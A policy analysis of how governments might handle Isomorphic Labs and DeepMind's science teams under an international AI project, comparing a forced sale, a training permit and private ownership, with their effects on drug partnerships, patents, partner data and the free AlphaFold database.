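In 2024, Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but the case was about free speech, and the Court didn't decide whether ByteDance was owed compensation. Congress acted because TikTok's owner was under the influence of a foreign adversary, so it would need a different justification to make an American parent company sell.

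A forced sale would largely avoid the treaty problem. The government could order Alphabet, GV and CapitalG to sell their shares and let MGX and Temasek keep theirs. Those two might complain that a rushed sale had lowered the value of their holdings, but that claim would be much weaker than one for losing the shares. The spin-off is therefore legally easier for Isomorphic than for DeepMind's science teams, which have no shares to sell until Google puts them into a company.

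### Getting the buyer approved

The 2021 Act would apply to any buyer, British or foreign. It requires buyers to notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, which include AI and synthetic biology. Ministers can also examine deals outside those sectors. They have 30 working days for an initial review and up to 75 more for a full assessment, and they can block the sale or attach conditions.

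Competition officials might also want to review the sale, especially if the buyer were a large drug company. Since 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to review some purchases of firms with hardly any sales, provided the buyer has at least a third of some British market and more than £350 million in British turnover. Officials would ask whether the new owner would stop Isomorphic from working for rival drug makers. A sale to a charity such as Biohub would be much less likely to raise this concern.

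Isomorphic also has an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so a foreign buyer might have to satisfy the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that this committee can block a foreign investor from gaining control, and sometimes from buying a significant minority stake. It can also cap a foreign holding or limit the investor's votes and access to information.

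A sale could take a year if the authorities reviewed it one after another. Governments that had ordered the sale could shorten this by agreeing on acceptable buyers beforehand. UK ministers can also set competition concerns aside, as they did in 2008 when they let Lloyds TSB buy the failing bank HBOS. That would be a poor precedent for Isomorphic, since a sale meant to make AI safer could give one drug company a lot of market power.

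### Leaving a unit where it is

An exemption needs the least law because it takes no property. Each member would pass a statute that bans large training runs outside the project but includes a permit for science. A court would normally treat the ban as a control on how companies use their property. The Convention allows such controls in the general interest, usually without compensation. American judges would consider how much money the owner had lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of restriction the government had imposed.

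A badly written permit could still lead to claims. If officials refused every application from Isomorphic, the company could run its engine but never improve it. Its investors might argue that this amounted to taking their shares. The treaty with the Emirates covers measures that have the same effect as expropriation, and separately guarantees "fair and equitable treatment". A reasoned refusal based on a real danger would probably survive a claim, but an unexplained refusal, or one that favoured an American competitor, might not.

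Withdrawing a permit would be riskier than refusing one. Investors who had put in another few billion dollars after the government approved Isomorphic's work could say they had relied on that approval. The statute should therefore state from the start when officials may suspend or cancel a permit. These terms would make a permit less valuable to investors but keep the exemption reversible, which is one of the main reasons for choosing an exemption.

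### Keeping the whole project in companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would avoid expropriation by leaving general AI itself to companies. One or more corporations would develop it under government regulation, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. Bostrom describes the model as close to the present situation and doesn't claim to have much confidence in it.

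Defence contractors reduce the risk of seizure by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. Bostrom expects AI companies to be more exposed, because they may make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public may blame them for lost jobs. He argues that if politically powerful people in many countries owned shares in these companies, they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. The host government could also promise not to nationalise a company, and the company could put data centres in several countries so that no single state could take them all.

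Anyone who tried to seize Isomorphic would have to deal with investors from Abu Dhabi and Singapore, as well as several well-connected California venture firms. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's stake also gives British ministers a reason to want the company to do well. These holdings would make a seizure harder, but they wouldn't give Isomorphic a legal right to prevent one.

Bostrom also thinks governments can control companies well enough without owning them. The United States buys most of its weapons from private firms, vets their staff, places its own officials in their factories and restricts their exports. It could apply the same controls to an AI company.

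Supporters of an international project can reply that this gives up the monopoly, and with it the ability to slow down without being overtaken. That is true of the version with several competing companies, but Bostrom also describes one with a single leading company. Governments would help that company by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips and letting it buy those competitors. It might get a long lead, but its shareholders would still want a return, and China could continue its own projects. Bostrom concedes that a jointly operated project might give countries better assurances about one another.

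The single-company version would bring back the worry that Alphabet, if chosen, would favour Isomorphic. If governments chose another company, Alphabet might lose its frontier lab through a forced merger, and someone would again have to decide whether the protein scientists went with it.

The promise not to expropriate would also need an exception. A government that had guaranteed the property of every AI company couldn't later absorb a science unit whose models turned out to be dangerous without breaking its word to shareholders. It could instead promise not to take a company but keep the power to restrict any dangerous model the company made. Investors would then know which risk they were accepting when they bought shares.

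## What each choice would do to drug programmes, partners and open science

Compensation for Isomorphic would go to its shareholders. It wouldn't help the drug companies that have given Isomorphic confidential data, or patients whose medicine arrived two years late because the company changed hands. The medicine most at risk is a cancer drug that Isomorphic hasn't named, which will probably be the first drug the company designed itself to reach a clinical trial.

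### Partnered research and Isomorphic's own drugs

Isomorphic has two sources of income, according to The Pharma Letter. In partnered research, a larger drug company chooses a target, usually a protein for the drug to act on, and Isomorphic designs molecules for it. The partner pays upfront, pays more if the work passes agreed milestones, and pays royalties if the drug goes on sale. Isomorphic also develops its own drugs, which it plans to license to other companies after early-stage trials, Fortune (2025) reports. The cancer drug appears to be one of these, so it won't earn anything until another company licenses it.

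| Partner | Announced | Work | Upfront payment | Conditional milestones | Royalties on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Small molecules for several targets | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion | Up to low double-digit percentages |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Small molecules for three targets | $37.5 million, plus some research costs | Up to $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double-digit percentages |
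| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several targets and types of drug | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MSD (Merck & Co. in the United States) | November 2026 | Small molecules for one cancer target | Yes, amount undisclosed | Yes, amount undisclosed | Yes, rates undisclosed |

The upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis come to $82.5 million, less than 3% of what the two companies could pay Isomorphic Labs before royalties. The headline of Isomorphic's Lilly announcement gives $1.7 billion as the potential value of the whole deal (Isomorphic Labs, 2024), but that figure covers only milestone payments, most of which Lilly may never have to make. Isomorphic had no turnover in 2023 and lost £60 million, according to Sifted, so the upfront payments would have covered roughly one more year of losses at that rate.

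Novartis seems satisfied so far. The original agreement covered three unnamed targets (Isomorphic Labs, 2024), and a year later Novartis added up to three more programmes on the same financial terms (Isomorphic Labs, 2025).

In the newer deals, the partner does most of the work after the design stage. Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and develops the drugs further, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026). MSD will handle preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales, though Isomorphic Labs can share development costs in return for higher royalties. Once MSD has a molecule it wants, it can therefore continue developing it whatever happens to Isomorphic. The cancer drug lacks this protection until another company licenses it.

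### When the first trial might start

Hassabis said in 2025 that Isomorphic would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (CNA, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*). In May he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" about 2025 and had meant preclinical work, which comes before any test in people (Quartz, 2026). By November he was declining to give a new date for the cancer drug. He said its regulatory submissions were on track and the company would have more to announce in 2027 (NDTV, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*, a syndicated Bloomberg report).

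None of Isomorphic's drugs had entered a clinical trial by 17 November (pharmaphorum, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round*, 2026). Reports differ on how close the first one is. The Pharma Letter reports that several candidates are in the final safety studies a company needs before it asks American regulators for permission to test a drug in people. But NDTV reports that the company is only "near preclinical studies" for its first cancer programme, which would put a trial further off and doesn't fit well with what Hassabis said in May. The accounts may be using "preclinical" in different senses.

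The drug could easily still be waiting for its first trial when governments decided what to do with Isomorphic, which would be a bad time for a delay.

### How a delay uses up a patent

A patent normally lasts 20 years from the day the company files for it. Drug companies usually file before trials begin, in case a rival patents the same molecule first, so years of the patent term pass while the drug is still being tested.

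Suppose Isomorphic files a patent on the cancer drug, starts trials in year 4, applies for approval in year 11 and gets it in year 12. The drug then has eight years on the market before its patent expires. A two-year delay would cut this to six. If the drug sold $1 billion a year and Isomorphic received a 10% royalty, the delay would cost Isomorphic $200 million and the company selling the drug much more.

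American law can extend a drug's patent to make up for some of the time spent in testing and review. The extension equals half the length of the trials plus the whole of the regulator's review, but it can't exceed five years or keep the patent running for more than 14 years after approval.

| Case | Trials start | Approval | Patent years left | Years left with the American extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
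| No delay | Year 4 | Year 12 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Two-year delay before trials | Year 6 | Year 14 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Two-year pause during trials | Year 4 | Year 14 | 6 | 11 |

The extension restores none of the two years lost to a delay before the trials, because the law counts only the trials and the review. If the pause came during the trials, the extension would in principle restore one year, but the five-year limit reduces that to six months.

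Isomorphic could delay filing for molecules it hasn't yet patented, but it would have to keep them secret until it filed, and a company with a similar model might find them first.

### The cancer drug inside the international project

If the project absorbed Isomorphic, it would own the drug's patent, and its members would have to decide who could make the drug. Intelsat's members had free access to all inventions, but under that rule a company that paid for the drug's trials would face copies from firms in every other member country, so no company would want to pay. Publishing new molecules before filing for a patent would cause the same problem, because a molecule normally can't be patented once it has been published.

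The project would do better to give one company an exclusive licence and ask for low prices in return. Under Forethought's draft, though, most of the founding members would have to approve that as a major decision. Governments might spend months choosing between an American company and a Japanese one while the patent's term ran down. The founding agreement should let the science unit's managers decide on drug licences.

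Isomorphic plans to pay for the first trials with investors' money, whereas the project would have to use taxpayers' money or license the drug earlier for a lower price. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. Hassabis says Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes under way, so at that rate about two would become medicines even if all of them reached trials. Venture investors accept such odds, but a finance minister might not accept them from a body set up to make AI safe. The members' regulators would also have to judge a drug that their own governments owned.

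The staff might not fit in either. Colin Murdoch, Isomorphic's former president, said that designing drugs takes chemists, pharmacologists and biologists, and that DeepMind had no career ladder for them (Pratty, 2026, *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*). This was one reason for setting up a separate company in 2021. A project full of AI researchers could have the same trouble keeping these scientists, and work on a drug heading for trials depends more on them than on people who train models.

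### Partners' secrets in a body that governments own

MSD is supplying some of its data to Isomorphic for use only in their collaboration. Contracts for such collaborations usually forbid passing data to anyone else without consent, so MSD could ask for its data back before a transfer.

Returning the files may not be enough. Jaderberg told Nature, in an article that Scientific American republished as *'An AlphaFold 4'*, that Isomorphic has used different data sources to make separate versions of IsoDDE for work with its partners. If one version was trained on a partner's experiments, its weights contain some of what that partner knows. The project would have to delete that version or persuade the partner to let the project keep it.

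Partners would have good reasons to refuse. Japan and Germany, both proposed founders, have large drug companies that compete with MSD. Health services in member countries also negotiate the prices of MSD's drugs, and they could bargain harder if they knew which of its projects were failing. Novartis is Swiss, so it would be giving secrets to a body in which its government might have no vote.

The project could keep each partner's data on separate computers, with separate staff, as Britain required for QinetiQ's advising and selling teams. That might satisfy a partner with one early-stage programme, but Lilly and Novartis have several. It would be simpler to let Isomorphic finish its existing designs and hand them to the partners before the transfer, since the partners do the rest of the work anyway. The project would then inherit the royalties without seeing most of the data. However, it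 would struggle to sign new partners, and would lose their money and the experimental results that help improve the models.

### The drug after a sale

If Isomorphic were sold, it would keep the patent, and its contracts with partners would mostly stay the same. A partner might want to leave if a competitor bought the company. Lilly, for example, would be unlikely to welcome Novartis as the owner.

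Computing would be the harder problem. In 2024 Isomorphic offered both Lilly and Novartis "access to massive computing power", much of which presumably comes from Google. In November 2026 Hassabis called being close to Google's cloud an advantage. Jensen Huang had just resigned from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, and some AI companies were worried about getting enough chips. Google designs its own, and if Isomorphic has written its software for those, moving to Nvidia's could take months. Programmes at an earlier stage would have to wait, but the cancer drug would hardly be affected, because chemists have presumably finished most of its design.

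The buyer would also need licences from Google. DeepMind and Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3 together and haven't published how they divided the rights. IsoDDE's models may also use code or patented methods that belong to Google, although Jaderberg calls the models "profoundly different" from other efforts. The buyer would want permanent permission to use and modify any such code and methods, and a guarantee that it would continue if the international project later took over DeepMind.

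Isomorphic's agents may need a licence too. In its November 2026 funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs described "proprietary agents" that work with IsoDDE's models, but it did not say which model the agents run on. If they run on Gemini, the sale would have to include access to it, which Google might no longer be allowed to provide.

Isomorphic could probably afford to leave Alphabet. It spent £49 million on research in 2023. Even if it now spent twenty times as much, the money it raised in November 2026 would last almost four years. Quartz reported that Hassabis called full separation "definitely one of the options". But Alphabet has invested in every outside round, and a rule barring frontier labs from being shareholders would exclude Alphabet from the next one. Isomorphic's plan to license its drugs after early trials would help, since later trials cost far more.

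### The drug under a permit

An exemption would disrupt the cancer drug least, because testing a molecule that already exists doesn't require training a new model. Isomorphic would keep its partners and its access to Google's computers. It would have to admit inspectors, and its investors would have to accept that governments could withdraw the permit.

Inspection needn't be expensive for a company the size of Isomorphic. Ten resident inspectors at, say, £200,000 a year each would cost £2 million a year, about 4% of Isomorphic's research spending in 2023 and probably a much smaller share now. Rerunning 1% of its training to check its declarations would add about 1% to the training bill. The same ten inspectors would ruin a small start-up, so the project should pay for them or charge by company size.

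Inspectors would want to see the training data, and some of it may belong to partners. Isomorphic could let inspectors examine the data on Isomorphic's own machines without taking copies, and could ask new partners to agree to this when they sign. Few drug companies would agree to MIRI's version, in which the technical body passes what it receives to the American and Chinese governments.

The effect on investors could be much larger than the cost of inspection. If there were a 5% chance each year that governments would withdraw the permit, the chance of withdrawal within ten years would be about 40%. If withdrawal halved the company's value, the expected loss would be about 20%, or $10 billion on the valuation of roughly $50 billion that Bloomberg reported in November.

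Halving the value is a guess, but Isomorphic's investors are paying largely for its ability to train better models. Hassabis says he is building a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year" rather than focusing on any specific drug. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia Capital, which invested in Isomorphic, is confident partly because the company has identified scaling laws for its models. These let a company predict how much a model will improve with more computing and data, so they are worth much less to one that isn't allowed to train a larger model.

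Drugs already in development would keep most of their value. Governments could reassure investors by promising that losing a training permit would never stop a clinical trial or prevent Isomorphic from using its existing models, unless one of those models was dangerous.

### Who would keep the free science going

DeepMind's scientists also do work that brings in little or no money. The best-known example is the AlphaFold database, which opened in July 2021 and is free to use. DeepMind built it with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which is part of EMBL, a research laboratory funded jointly by a group of mostly European governments. The database now has more than 260 million predicted protein structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. The partners renewed their agreement in October 2025, according to EMBL.

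EMBL-EBI staff manage the database, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. The existing predictions should therefore stay online under all three choices, as long as the institute has the right to publish them.

New predictions need a lot of computing. In March 2026 the AlphaFold database gained almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes, groups of proteins that work together. According to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, Nvidia supplied the AI infrastructure and helped run the predictions, while EMBL-EBI brought the partners together and contributed expertise in managing data. The institute can evidently get computing outside Google, but so far it has come from another company, which could also lose interest.

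An international project that absorbed DeepMind's science teams would have plenty of chips and a reason to give its members something useful, such as the free database of protein structures. But security officials might want to restrict the database's collection of structures from potential pandemic viruses, which scientists use to develop vaccines. A drug company that bought the teams would earn nothing from a free database, so governments would have to make its upkeep a condition of the sale and probably pay for it.

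Under an exemption, Google would maintain its part of AlphaFold for as long as it wanted. Scientific American reported that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free caused friction inside Google because it brought in little direct revenue, and Hassabis no longer runs the lab. The prediction server is more at risk than the database because somebody has to pay for chips each time a scientist submits a new protein. Governments could protect both by giving EMBL-EBI a fixed amount of computing each year, whoever employed the scientists.

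DeepMind's other projects would need different hosts. EMBL-EBI already stores genetic data and could host AlphaGenome. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which governments also fund together, is the obvious host for the weather work. DeepMind trained its GraphCast forecasting model on the centre's historical data, and the centre now runs its own AI model, so forecasters would cope if DeepMind stopped. DeepMind has also trained software to control the hot plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne. DeepMind's fusion specialists could work for a reactor's operator, though they would lose the colleagues who build their training tools.

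A sale would probably split up these teams, since few buyers want genomics, weather and fusion together. Absorption or an exemption could keep them in one place. Some of the work may depend on Gemini. *Google DeepMind démantèle l'équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini*, an article on the French site KultureGeek, says that former AlphaFold researchers joined genomics, enzyme and fusion projects based on Gemini. If that's right, an outside host could keep the results but might not be able to continue the research.

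### From open to closed under the same owner

Leaving the science with Alphabet wouldn't guarantee that other scientists could use it. DeepMind published the code for running AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and within a year it let companies as well as academics use the model weights. In 2024 it at first held back the code for AlphaFold 3, then offered the weights only for academic research. In 2026 Isomorphic described IsoDDE in a 27-page report that gives outsiders little idea of how to build something similar, and Scientific American reports that the company has no plans to reveal more.

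The openness of the ESM models changed with each new owner, but Alphabet owned the developers of AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE throughout. Those models probably became less open because they came closer to being a product. AlphaFold 2 is somewhat useful to almost every biologist, while its successors help with drug design, which is Isomorphic's business.

Other scientists have so far caught up, at least with AlphaFold 3, by building their own versions. A compute limit could make this harder. Under MIRI's draft, a university would need American and Chinese approval to train a model of that size. If Isomorphic got a permit easily because it had lawyers and a good record, while universities waited, the treaty would make its secret models harder to reproduce than they are now.

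Governments could make publication a condition of a permit to train a scientific model above the compute limit. A company might have to release the weights after three years, unless a biosecurity regulator objected. By then the company could have patented the best molecules it had found with the model. Isomorphic's investors would dislike this requirement, because rivals could use the model to look for other molecules. But a company that wanted to keep a model secret could train it below the limit.
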